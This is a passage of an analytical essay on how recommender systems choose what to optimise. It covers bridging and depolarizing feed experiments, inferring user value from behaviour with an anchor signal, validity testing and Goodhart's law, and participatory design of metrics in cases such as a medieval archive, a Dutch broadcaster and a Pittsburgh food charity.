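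Facebook's loss of 22 seconds a day was between 6% and 7% of the time people in the study spent on it in their computer's browser, which averaged about five and a half minutes a day. By the same calculation, X gained about 11% and Reddit lost about 11%. Companies launch new versions for gains far smaller than 6%, such as NetEase's 1% increase in listening time per session. A Facebook manager who read this study would have good reason to think that a less divisive feed would lose the company money.

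The overall figures for time also seem to be mistaken. The paper presents them as the average for all five rankings, but they almost exactly match the figures it gives elsewhere for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone. A simple average of the five rankings' results would be about −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. Time still falls on Facebook and Reddit and rises on X, but the gain on X is less than half as large as the paper reports, mainly because Diverse Approval reduced time there.

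The other experiments had mixed results. The 2024 version of the paper by Piccardi and colleagues reported that hiding hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, describing the published version, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. So the same experiment could count as a loss or a gain in engagement, depending on whether a company measures likes per day or likes per post seen.

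Challenging Stereotypes is the clearest example of a ranking whose success depends on the metric. People who used it liked, shared or otherwise responded to posts about 11% more often than they otherwise would have, but they reported a worse experience. A company would launch the ranking if it judged by engagement and reject it if it judged by those reports. Engagement may have risen while experience worsened because people respond to a surprising political post by arguing with it.

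Reducing polarization can also conflict with improving people's experience. Add News reduced polarization the most but also had the worst effect on experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news upsets people, or that the inserted articles pushed out posts they valued. Users could fairly object to a less pleasant feed whose benefit is that they feel slightly warmer towards people who vote differently. This objection is weaker for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which reduced polarization by about as much without a detectable effect on experience, though the study is too small to show that it was better than Add News.

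### Choosing what counts as bridging and polarization

These experiments replace a company's target with the researchers' own, which involves just as many decisions. Researchers use the word "bridging" for at least three different measures. In Burton's experiment, a post is bridging if liberals and conservatives actually approved of it. In Diverse Approval, it is bridging if a language model predicts that people in both parties would like it. In Uprank Bridging, it depends on how the post is written, regardless of who agrees with it. A courteous, well-reasoned argument for banning abortion could score well on Uprank Bridging and badly on the other two measures, while a rude joke about Congress might do the opposite.

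Scoring the posts involves further choices. Diverse Approval had the model rate each post from 1 to 5 for an average Democrat and an average Republican, then used the lower rating, which applies the rule of judging by the worst-served person to two imaginary readers. Nobody systematically checked whether the model's ratings matched those of actual Democrats and Republicans. Uprank Bridging's designers had also planned to reward nuance, but dropped it when they found that their software was mostly detecting long comments.

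*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* uses a list of weights much like Twitter's. A personal story adds up to 1/6 to a post's score, and moral outrage subtracts up to 1/18. Suppose a woman describes how a hospital turned her brother away and condemns the people who run it. If the software rates her post 0.9 on both qualities, the post gains 0.15 for the story and loses 0.05 for the outrage. If she condemns the hospital without telling the story, the outrage only lowers her post's score. Someone who holds the critical theory of democracy, which values angry voices from the margins, would object to any penalty for outrage. The other theories support the penalty more, especially the deliberative theory.

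Piccardi's eight features raise similar questions. Most people would agree that one of them, support for political violence, is bad for democracy. But someone who thinks the other party is planning something terrible may consider it her duty to oppose cooperation between the parties, which is another of the features. Requiring at least four features before a post counts as hostile offers some protection, because a post that only rejected a compromise would not qualify.

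The definition of polarization matters just as much. Stray and colleagues measure the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. If a Democrat rates Democrats at 80 degrees and Republicans at 30, the gap is 50. It falls to 45 if she rates Republicans five degrees higher, or if she rates Democrats five degrees lower and Republicans the same as before. In the experiment, people became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by about the same amount, and neither change was statistically significant alone. Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings about the other party. The two results, 1.5 degrees and 2.1, therefore measure different things, although Stray and colleagues describe them as similar.

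It is also unclear how much a few degrees matter. Stray and colleagues want political conflict to become constructive, not to disappear, and they use affective polarization as one sign of whether this is happening. They acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that affective polarization leads people to support violence or abandon democratic norms. In their study, polarization fell while support for violence stayed the same. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the rankings helped for someone who cares about polarization because it might lead to violence.

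The experiments still have value, and their targets are not arbitrary. The researchers published their formulas and stated in advance which outcomes they would measure, so critics can object to a particular weight or survey question. Few platforms give critics this much detail.

### Phones, creators and whole platforms

Browser extensions work on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants' phones still showed the platforms' usual feeds, which probably weakened the effects. The participants were also unusual, since the organisers had to contact more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who were eligible and willing to install the extension and keep it for at least a week.

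A more basic limit is that each experiment changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* predicts larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. People who are less polarized share less divisive material, which would improve their friends' feeds too. Politicians and journalists who want an audience would also have a reason to write more constructively.

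People who write for an audience might respond to a new ranking formula as its designers hope, but they also learn to satisfy a formula without doing so. X rewarded replies and later had to label posts that seemed intended only to attract them. If platforms rewarded compassion and personal stories, campaign staff could soon produce both in large quantities, and the ranking software might not be able to distinguish them from sincere posts. A browser extension that reranks feeds can't test this, because almost nobody who writes posts knows or cares how a few thousand volunteers' feeds are ranked.

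The same limit applies to the null results. Removing engagement ranking from a few users' feeds can't undo its effect on what everyone else posts. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Meta studies and their own audit. If years of engagement ranking have led people to write angrier posts, those posts will also appear in a chronological feed, and the comparison will understate the effect of ranking for engagement.

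Some members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let Bluesky users choose feeds of this kind. It should show whether such rankings can work outside an experiment. But politicians will still have little reason to write differently unless a large share of users choose these feeds.

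## Building a measure from a stated value

Twitter's engineers and the researchers who designed Uprank Bridging chose the weights in their ranking formulas themselves. A team still has to make such choices if it lists only what it wants people to see less of. As Stray and colleagues point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a rule against false news doesn't settle which true stories to recommend. But a team could state what it wants, then use data to work out how strongly each kind of behaviour indicates it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) developed a way of doing this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* and applied it to data from millions of Twitter users.

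### Value as a hidden variable

The method treats value as real but not directly observable. For each post a person sees, a variable V is 1 if she values the post and 0 if she doesn't. The method aims to calculate the probability that V is 1, given everything she did with the post, such as clicking, replying or lingering. A recommender system can then try to maximise that probability instead of a weighted sum of behaviours.

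A designer can't infer V from records of behaviour alone, because the same clicks fit many ideas of what people value. The designer has to supply one link between behaviour and value, called the *anchor*. For example, Twitter let people press "See less often" on a notification about a tweet, and the researchers assumed that nobody pressed it on a notification they valued.

The choice of anchor helps determine what V means. If the anchor is "See less often", a valued tweet is roughly one where the person doesn't want to see fewer tweets like it. If the anchor were the report-abuse button, a dull but harmless tweet might also count as valued. Milli, Belli and Hardt warn against using likes as the anchor, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

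The method needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else people did with a post, the chance that they press the button depends on whether they value it.
- Pressing the button doesn't influence the other behaviours. (It is usually the last thing someone does with a post.)
- Once someone has pressed the button, it makes no difference what she did first. A press after a click is as sure a sign as a press without one.

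These seem reasonable for a button that people press deliberately. The second could still fail, because someone who has just asked for fewer notifications may then switch them off altogether.

### How much a click shows

The researchers first needed to know how often people click on posts they value and on posts they don't. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had selected, and assumed that people valued a larger share of the selected ones.

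Suppose people click on 22% of random posts and 26% of selected posts, and the designer assumes that they value 20% of the random posts and 60% of the selected ones. Let *a* be the click rate for valued posts and *b* the rate for the others. If these rates are the same in both sets, then:

0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.22

0.6*a* + 0.4*b* = 0.26

The only solution is *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.20. If people value 500 of 1,000 posts, they click on 150 of those and 100 of the others, so a clicked post is 60% likely to be one the person values.

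The answer changes if the designer makes a different assumption about the same clicks:

| Assumed share valued, random posts | Assumed share valued, selected posts | Click rate, valued posts | Click rate, other posts | Chance that a clicked post is valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% | 38% | 18% | 68% |
| 0% | 50% | 30% | 22% | 58% |

The last row uses the shares that the Twitter researchers assumed. All three rows fit the click rates perfectly, so collecting more clicks would not show which is right. The assumed shares depend on what the designer means by "value" as well as on facts. A designer who means posts that people are glad, a week later, to have read would probably assume a lower share than one who means posts that people enjoy at the time.

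So the method still relies on the designer's judgement, but it makes that judgement easier to see. A colleague who thinks 60% is too generous can say so and recalculate, whereas she would have little idea how to object to a weight of 0.5 for a click.

Milli, Belli and Hardt call this step a heuristic that gives only a rough estimate. If Twitter had built the old algorithm to attract clicks, for example, people might click more on its selections for reasons unrelated to value, and the calculation would wrongly count those extra clicks as evidence of value.

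### From the anchor to other behaviours

The anchor makes it possible to interpret everything else people do. Continuing with the same 1,000 posts and the first set of assumptions:

1. People clicked on 250 posts, of which they valued 150.
2. Suppose they pressed "See less often" on 10 of the 250. By assumption they valued none of those 10, so they pressed the button on 10 of the 100 clicked posts they didn't value, or 10%.
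3. Suppose they also replied to 50 of the 250 posts, and pressed the button on one of those 50. If people press it on a tenth of the clicked posts they don't value, one press implies about 10 such posts. They must have valued the other 40.
4. A reply to a clicked post therefore makes it 80% likely that the person valued it.

The same reasoning works for combinations of behaviours. Milli, Belli and Hardt prove that, given the designer's assumptions, only one set of probabilities fits the data. The first assumption about the anchor is essential. If people pressed the button equally often on posts they valued and posts they didn't, we couldn't estimate the proportion of valued posts from the number of presses.

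Step 3 also assumes that people who reply are as ready to press the button as anyone else. If they press it on only 5% of the clicked posts they don't value, each press represents 20 such posts, and the chance that a reply indicates value falls from 80% to 60%. This is a serious worry, because *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* notes that some people use such controls much more than others.

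### What the Twitter study found

The researchers fitted their model to three days of data on notifications such as "Users A, B and C just liked this tweet". They had to specify which behaviours depend on which others, and they compared three versions. The simplest linked behaviours only through value. The second added practical requirements, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it. The full version also allowed for people being more likely to press "See less often" after clicking on or opening a notification.

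| What the person did | Chance she valued the tweet: simplest version | Second version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 36% | 57% | 93% |
| Liked the tweet | 58% | 67% | 95% |
| Reposted it | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| Lingered for more than 20 seconds | 2% | 30% | 99% |
| Quoted it | 100% | 100% | 100% |

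Most of the probabilities from the simplest version were negative, which is impossible, so the researchers replaced them with zero. In the second version, a click lowered the chance of value below the starting 50%, which made clicking look like a sign of dislike. The full version accounted for the fact that people often have to look at a tweet before they can tell that they want fewer like it.

The full version also captured distinctions that a fixed list of weights would miss. When someone stayed in the app for a long time, the probability of value was 91% if they had entered the app by opening the notification, but only 64% if they had clicked on the notification while already in the app.

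Much of this is believable. A reply was slightly weaker evidence of value than a like, yet Twitter's published feed weights counted one reply as much as 27 likes, which looks hard to justify as a measure of value alone. But lingering for 20 seconds came out as better evidence than a like, although people also linger over things that appal them. Quoting a tweet came out as certain proof of value, although people sometimes quote a tweet to mock it. The method gives this result for any action when nobody who took it also pressed the button.

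The researchers chose the full version after the second version gave results they considered unreasonable. The change was justified because they had evidence that people click before pressing the button. Still, when researchers revise a model until it matches their expectations, the match is weak evidence that the model is right.

### Testing whether the measure is valid

A measure is *valid* to the extent that it captures the construct it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach stress that this is a matter of degree. Five of the tests they describe apply to a recommender system as follows:

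- *Face validity* is whether the results look plausible. A measure of value that ranked accidental clicks above reposts would fail.
- *Content validity* is whether the measure covers the whole construct. If an app records only clicks, no calculation will extract a full account of what people value from them.
- *Convergent validity* is whether the measure agrees with other good measures of the same thing. Posts with a high chance of being valued should also do well when a survey asks people about them.
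- *Predictive validity* is whether the measure predicts something related that didn't go into it, such as whether people still have notifications switched on three months later.
- *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure. If users press "See less often" more on tweets by women, ranking by V will make women harder to find.

The last test can't be purely technical, because someone has to decide which consequences are unacceptable. Jacobs and Wallach put the question as "What world do we wish to live in?" Even a measure that predicts survey answers perfectly could be one that a company shouldn't use.

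Milli, Belli and Hardt describe similar tests but carried out only one, checking whether the behaviours were related to value and to one another as they expected. They didn't compare V with survey answers, check whether it differed by the author's sex or race, or report what happened to users when Twitter used it to choose their notifications. They declined to report engagement, which was reasonable because a measure designed to differ from engagement can't be judged by engagement alone. But they could have reported how many users complained or left, a test they suggest themselves. The study shows that a company can calculate such a measure on a large scale, but not that anybody received better notifications.

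### Other anchors

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, used a simpler version of the method on links shared on Facebook in 2017. Their anchor was the "love" reaction, and they judged how well every other reaction indicated value by its correlation with "love". They then divided each correlation by the reaction's prediction variance, a measure of how unreliably a system could predict it. A reaction with a correlation of 0.8 and a prediction variance of 4 gets a weight of 0.2, while one with a correlation of 0.4 and a variance of 1 gets twice that weight, 0.4, even though it is a poorer sign of value.

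Ranking links by these weights produced more value than ranking them by Facebook's own weights, as expected, since the researchers had defined value by the "love" reaction. The highest-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, which is more impressive because neither was part of the definition. The test used past data, so it can't show how people would have responded to the new ranking.

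Companies have increasingly used survey answers as the strong signal. A survey can go to a random sample of people, whereas a button records only those who choose to press it. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* were using models that predict survey answers. One reported that its predictions typically correlated with people's actual answers at only about 0.2.

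Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video they had just watched matched their interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that Facebook's older rules had classed as matching a person's interests did so by that person's own rating. A model trained on the ratings raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. To train the model, Meta converted the five-point scale into a yes or no, so it had to decide which ratings counted as a yes. Asking about interests was also a choice, since a video of a car crash might interest a person who would rather not have seen it.

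Survey answers are scarce. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, the Chinese platform Kuaishou shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and people respond less than 2% of the time, so it gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so the answers provide little information about videos that people abandon at once. The people who answer may also be unrepresentative, and *USM* (2024) tries to correct for this by modelling who submits a survey.

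Kuaishou's researchers checked the questionnaire's convergent validity by comparing people's answers with their behaviour. People had engaged less than usual with videos they said they were dissatisfied with, and more than usual with videos they were satisfied with. This agreement is only limited evidence that the questionnaire works, because the researchers had introduced it after judging behaviour a poor guide to satisfaction. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with poorly validated ones can create a false sense of security. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) provides a different kind of check by linking people's perceptions of individual items to whether they keep using a platform.

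The most recent of these systems is closer to the original method because it again treats value as hidden. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for YouTube Shorts that first estimates how much of a person's behaviour is predictable from the video's length, her habits and her current session. It explains the rest with three hidden factors: how much she watches, how actively she responds, and whether her response is positive or negative. Survey answers and negative feedback determine which end of the third factor counts as positive. Without a constraint like this, the factors could be reversed or mixed together and fit the data equally well.

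The YouTube score uses the first and third factors. Chang and colleagues leave out the second because readiness to respond isn't evidence of liking. In a 14-day test, the model raised YouTube's main metric of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. The paper doesn't define that metric, so outsiders can examine the reasoning behind the ranking but not the standard YouTube used to judge its success.

### When a measure becomes a target

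A measure may stop working once people try to raise it, even if it worked well before anyone acted on it. This is *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and it is the most serious objection to building a system around any measure of value, even a carefully validated one.

Video recommenders that maximised clicks rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 YouTube began to maximise watch time along with clicks, and reported that clicks fell at first but more people kept using the service in the long run. Watch time favours long videos, which can collect more minutes than short ones that people like better. Judging videos by the share of each video that people watch favours short ones. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) add in *What are you optimizing for?* that moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure.

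The decline can be slow enough to go unnoticed. Facebook removed most of the penalties for low-quality posts from the feeds of a random group of users. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, the group saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but was less active than other users after two years. An ordinary test lasting a week or two would have favoured removing the penalties.

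Milli, Pierson and Garg analysed what happens when creators try to manipulate a ranking. In their model, two creators compete for one user's attention, and each can put effort into attracting clicks or likes without improving the work. Both end up putting in the same effort, so the better item comes first as often as before, and the only loss is the creators' wasted effort. This result is too reassuring, because the model assumes that manipulation is equally hard for both creators and doesn't change the quality of their work. The paper cites a leaked Facebook document in which European political parties complained that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative. If so, the ranking changed what they said as well as how hard they competed.

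The hidden-variable method offers some protection because a team can keep recalculating. Suppose people learn to write tweets that provoke replies from readers who don't value them. In the earlier example, readers might then press "See less often" on three of the 50 posts they replied to, instead of one. The calculation would imply that they didn't value 30 of the 50, and the chance that a reply indicates value would fall from 80% to 40%. A formula with fixed weights would keep rewarding replies as before until someone noticed and changed the weights.

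Recalculating works only while the anchor keeps its meaning. If a political group got its members to press the button on opponents' tweets, their other actions on those tweets would start to count as signs of dislike, whoever took them. Surveys are harder to manipulate because creators can't choose who receives them. But platforms that use surveys mostly rank by predicted answers rather than actual ones, and Meta's predictions, for example, draw on its predictions of ordinary behaviour, which creators can influence.

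A company can also keep a separate measure that it never uses for ranking. Kuaishou and Meta both judged their new systems partly by the same survey question used to train them, so a system that had only become good at getting the desired answer would have looked like a success. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of what a service recommended to them over the past month and asking how happy they are with it. If satisfaction with single videos rose while satisfaction with the month's recommendations fell, the company would know something had gone wrong.

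Goodhart's law applies to clicks and watch time at least as much as to a measure built from a stated value, so it is no reason to prefer them. Writing the value down helps with the problem the law describes, because people can notice that a measure has drifted from its purpose only if they know what the purpose was. At Twitter, three researchers wrote the value down without asking the people who received the notifications or wrote the tweets.

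## Deriving metrics with the people affected

The people a recommender system affects can help define the metrics used to evaluate it. Designers in other fields have long worked this way, a practice called participatory design. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) describes it as a political stance as well as a method, because its supporters wanted to make design more democratic. In a related approach, value-sensitive design, designers build technology around the values of the people it affects, including those who never use it. A value-sensitive designer of a music service would talk to songwriters and concert promoters as well as listeners.

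### The staged method

Burke and colleagues adapt value-sensitive design to recommender systems. They observe that researchers have generally devised fairness metrics without consulting the people concerned, and they recommend the following steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders. The company that runs the system usually knows who receives the recommendations and who supplies the items, and these people can suggest others.
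2. Ask each group about its values and goals, in interviews, focus groups or surveys, and work out who could suffer serious harm.
3. Choose or invent metrics that reflect those goals.
4. Show the results to members of the same groups, who judge whether each metric captures what they meant and separates good results from bad ones.
5. Combine the metrics, if the evaluator needs a single verdict.

Evaluators may have to return to an earlier step, for example when a songwriter mentions someone nobody had thought to invite. The fourth step does the most to keep designers from substituting their own values. An engineer who hears that musicians want "an audience" still has to guess what they mean, and this step lets the musicians correct that guess. Interview-only studies, such as the one of Chinese users and practitioners, stop before this step and produce no metric.

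### Checking the artist's metric

Burke and colleagues' metric for musicians, new listeners divided by existing audience, is hypothetical, so no musician has checked it. Suppose two of them did:

| | Established artist | New artist |
|---|---|---|
| New listeners who heard a recommended song to the end | 500 | 20 |
| Existing audience | 50,000 | 200 |
| Score | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The established artist reached 25 times as many new people, but the new artist's score is ten times as high. Because of the division, one new listener for the new artist counts as much as 250 for the established one. Someone who thinks a service should help newcomers get started might accept this. The established artist might object that she has to replace fans who stop listening, and that pleasing 500 listeners matters more than pleasing 20.

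She might suggest dividing instead by the number of non-fans who received the recommendation. If the service recommended her to 1,000 of them and the newcomer to 200, she would score 0.5 and the newcomer 0.1. This removes the assumption that small artists deserve more help. But a service could get a high score for a newcomer by recommending her only to a few people who were almost certain to like her, which wouldn't build much of an audience.

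Discussing such cases would also reveal plain mistakes. If half of the established artist's fans stopped listening, her score would double. An artist with no audience, who most needs an introduction, would have no score because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Musicians could spot these problems from the numbers without special training.

### Metrics for a medieval archive

In *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025) tried the first three steps with real people. They worked with Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters. They chose 25 experts from over 70 candidates, including archivists, digitisation specialists, developers, historians and publishers, and divided them into five groups by role. Each group met for an hour in March 2025 to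 discuss scenarios and react to provocative statements, such as the claim that a researcher needn't understand a recommendation as long as it is relevant.

People in several groups disliked the idea of recommending popular documents. One asked, "Why do I care if the charter is trending or not?" Another thought that a document nobody had looked at for 150 years might be a good place to start. The usual offline accuracy tests tend to give higher scores to systems that recommend popular items, so a team that relied on them could choose a system these experts would reject. However, one person from the group that runs the platform thought popularity might help newcomers find their way around.

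The three researchers used the discussions to propose eight "metric directions", two for each of four stages of historical research. One would assess whether a series of recommendations forms a coherent path through a topic. Another would track whether historians later use recommended documents in their publications. The directions describe what to measure, but most still need a formula.

Writing the formulas will bring back disagreements that the descriptions don't settle. One direction concerns how fairly the system represents different collections. Suppose one archive has contributed 90,000 charters and another 10,000. If the target is equal representation, which one participant favoured, each archive should get half the recommendations. If the target is the make-up of the whole collection, the first should get 90%. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues lean towards the second target when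 they describe imbalances relative to the collection's composition. But they also want to counter the bias in earlier generations' choices of what to digitise, and that bias helped determine the composition.

Five people discussing three topics for an hour have about four minutes each per topic, so it isn't surprising that they didn't settle this. The researchers have not yet implemented the metrics or tested them with users. They also acknowledge that their sample included few non-experts, which matters because participants disagreed about whether the site should serve scholars or a wider public.

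### Asking audiences about public value

Meese and Herbertson report that NPO, which oversees national public broadcasting in the Netherlands, uses an app to poll thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched. It then uses their answers as a weight when its recommender system ranks programmes.

In *Values in Public Service Media Recommenders*, Harbers, Willemsen and Rutten describe an earlier version, which they studied by attending meetings and interviewing staff and viewers. The algorithm weighed five factors: novelty, click-through rate, personalisation, how much of a programme people watched, and public value. Public value came from viewers' ratings on eight values. NPO's annual review, *Terugblik 2018* (2019), lists these as independence, reliability, pluriformity (giving room to many views), diversity, impact, social commitment, authenticity and individuality.

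It also reports that about 250 television titles scored an average of 8.1 for public value, against a target of 7.5, and that 93% of programmes met the target. This is a good result for a broadcaster, but when nearly every programme scores well, the ratings have little effect on the order of recommendations unless NPO spreads the scores out or gives them a large weight.

Pluriformity was the value that NPO's project team most wanted to promote. Harbers and colleagues found that the team spent many hours discussing what it meant, while the developers didn't know how to program it and didn't consider that their job. Most of the viewers interviewed had barely heard of the word. Ratings of single programmes can't fully measure pluriformity, because it is partly a property of a whole list. Three documentaries about farming, by a farmer, an ecologist and a supermarket director, might each get a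 low rating for being one-sided, but together they would give a viewer three points of view.

NPO's audience also has limited influence. Viewers rate how well a programme meets the eight values, but they can't use the ratings to add or remove values. Only people who chose to watch a programme rate it, and they probably think better of it than everyone else would.

Meese and Herbertson designed their project partly to avoid this second problem. They planned to collect a month of articles from News.com.au, a popular Australian news site, and group them by headline features. A nationally representative panel would then rate a sample from every group for personal and public interest, whether or not they would have read the articles. Software would use these ratings to estimate the value of the unrated articles. They had not yet run the survey when they published the plan in 2025.

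Meese and Herbertson's estimates may be less representative than their panel. The headline features they describe include how often people look up the names on Wikipedia, how emotional the wording is, and how surprising it is. These seem better suited to predicting attention than importance. A dull headline about new limits on lead in drinking water could score low on all three, although most people would call the story important once they understood it. The respondents also work from the researchers' short description of the public interest, so, as the researchers admit, the values don't come wholly from the public.

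### Voting on who gets donated food

The most thorough of these projects concerns food instead of media. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and schools to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers decided where each donation went, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff design a system that recommends organisations to the dispatcher. The main conflict was between sending food where people need it most and keeping volunteers' journeys short.

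The procedure had four parts:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented organisations and chose which should get a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty, and the time since the last donation. Software then found the weight for each factor that best predicted the person's choices.
2. Participants who continued wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each factor.
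3. They saw where the two models disagreed, and chose the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten of the 15 people who got this far preferred the model based on their choices, and five preferred their written rules.
4. Whenever a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the available organisations and the system adds up the votes. If there are 100 organisations, a model's first choice gets 99 points, its second 98 and its last none.

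Participants also said how much influence each group should have, and the researchers used the average of their answers. Dividing each group's share by its number of participants shows how much one person's model counted:

| Group | Participants | Share of votes | Votes per participant, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
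| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

The researchers tested the system on 1,760 past donations. *WeBuildAI* reports these results:

| | Dispatchers' actual decisions | The participants' system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area receiving a donation | 18.3% | 21.6% |
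| Median journey | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system therefore did better on both sides of the conflict, at least as measured. The Gini index needs careful reading, though, because choosing organisations at random ignores need and still gave a more equal score of 32. The participants wanted places in greater need to get more, and didn't want equality for its own sake.

### Who takes part and how much they count

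The people who eat the donated food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that they generally don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. This is a fair reason not to ask them to weigh a driver's travel time against a neighbourhood's poverty rate, but they could still have said what food they need and when they can collect it. The charity's staff recruited the other participants from their own contact list, and all but one were white.

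Supporters of participation can reply that a company deciding alone consults even fewer people, and that a poor selection of participants can be improved. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more people from minorities, and a representative survey like the Australian one would reach people who never answer a charity's emails. Burke and colleagues suggest interviewing until new participants stop raising new values. This works only for groups that somebody has thought to include, since more interviews with food pantry managers would not reveal what their clients were too embarrassed to tell them. Silence also doesn't mean consent, and *Power to the People* (2022) points out that refusing to take part can itself be a form of participation.

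Taking part doesn't give people equal influence either. At 412 Food Rescue, one staff member's model counted as much as those of eight donors or five recipient organisations. Lee and colleagues can defend this weighting on the grounds that participants wanted it. Thirteen of the 15 who were asked gave staff the most influence, because staff know the whole operation, and even donors gave donors little. That is a much better justification than a company's claim that it knows best. However, a food pantry that depends on the charity for supplies may hesitate to demand more power over it.

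The project dealt with this partly by making disagreement visible. The dispatcher's screen shows how each group ranked each organisation, so the staff can see when everyone else disagrees with them. One volunteer was pleased about this feature because she cared more than the staff did about poverty and access to food. But discovering the difference also lowered her trust in the charity. The risk of losing goodwill may explain why some organisations avoid such openness, but it doesn't justify doing so.

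### Views that form along the way

In Pittsburgh, the way researchers asked people about their values sometimes changed the answers, although the staged method might seem to assume that those values already exist and only need to be written down. When one staff member compared pairs of organisations, she thought about daily operations and gave most weight to travel time. When she wrote rules, she favoured areas with low incomes and high poverty. Her two models would have voted differently, and a sceptic could say that the researchers had created her values by choosing how to ask.

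Burke and colleagues accept that values take shape in discussion, and see this as a reason to borrow from theories of democratic debate. People often improve their views by discussing them. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When writing rules, the volunteer noticed the inconsistency and decided that size shouldn't matter. That view deserves more weight than the volunteer's earlier, inconsistent answers.

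This reply works best when people know what changed their minds. The staff member saw both of her models and chose the one based on her comparisons, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Most surveys ask in only one way, so their respondents can't compare the results of different methods. Researchers who can't offer that comparison could at least ask different people in different ways and check whether the resulting metrics rank the same system highest.

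### Cost and commitment

All this takes time. The Pittsburgh project lasted a year and paid participants $10 an hour. Eight of the 23 participants dropped out of the later sessions because their jobs or schedules changed. Burke and colleagues cite research finding that people working on fairness in industry have little freedom to consult widely, even when they think it would help. *The Right to AI* (2025) adds that participation is hard to extend to a whole country.

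Most of the work of involving affected people comes at the start. Once the Pittsburgh participants had built their models, the system could use them to vote on every donation in about five seconds, without another meeting. A survey like NPO's takes less work and reaches far more people, but each person contributes much less. This work seems easier to justify for a system that allocates food or jobs than for one that suggests songs, although a large music service could afford a few dozen interviews with musicians.

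A harder problem is that the organisation can usually ignore the result. The archive's experts produced proposals that nobody has to adopt. At NPO, public value was one factor of five, and the other four could outweigh it. *Focus op de kernwaarden*, Evaluatiecommissie NPO's review of the Dutch broadcaster, found a similar gap in the performance agreements between NPO and the government, which didn't adequately reflect NPO's core values. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) cites the Pittsburgh vote as a possible model for governing AI that many people help to build, but its own researchers assembled and ran their systems centrally.

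*The Right to AI* warns that people tire of consultations that lead to nothing. In Pittsburgh, the dispatcher sees the twelve organisations with the most votes and makes the final choice. Almost all the participants wanted it this way, since a dispatcher may know something that isn't in the system's data, such as which kitchen can use a crate of peaches. That is a good reason for some discretion, but it was dispatchers' discretion that produced the lopsided distribution the charity wanted to fix. The charity could keep both the discretion and the vote by recording when and why a dispatcher passes over the top choice, and showing participants the record.

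Companies have less reason to make such a promise. A streaming service that let musicians define a metric might find that the metric conflicted with revenue, and might also worry that musicians would learn to manipulate the ranking. Burke and colleagues leave open who should have an effective say, and on most platforms the company currently decides.

### Whether participation improves the outcome

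These projects show that the approach is possible. People with no background in programming built models that predicted their own decisions fairly well. One participant's later answers agreed 90% of the time with a model based on his choices and 76% of the time with rules he wrote himself. He still chose the rules because he thought policy should rest on principles. The archive study shows that an hour's discussion can uncover values that standard metrics miss.

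They don't show that participation leads to better recommendations. The Pittsburgh system was better than the dispatchers, but each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations on a busy day and tended to remember organisations that had recently received some. Any algorithm that considered every eligible organisation might have beaten them, even if one engineer had chosen the weights without consulting anyone. The system also had an easier task, because the simulation included only some of the practical constraints dispatchers face.

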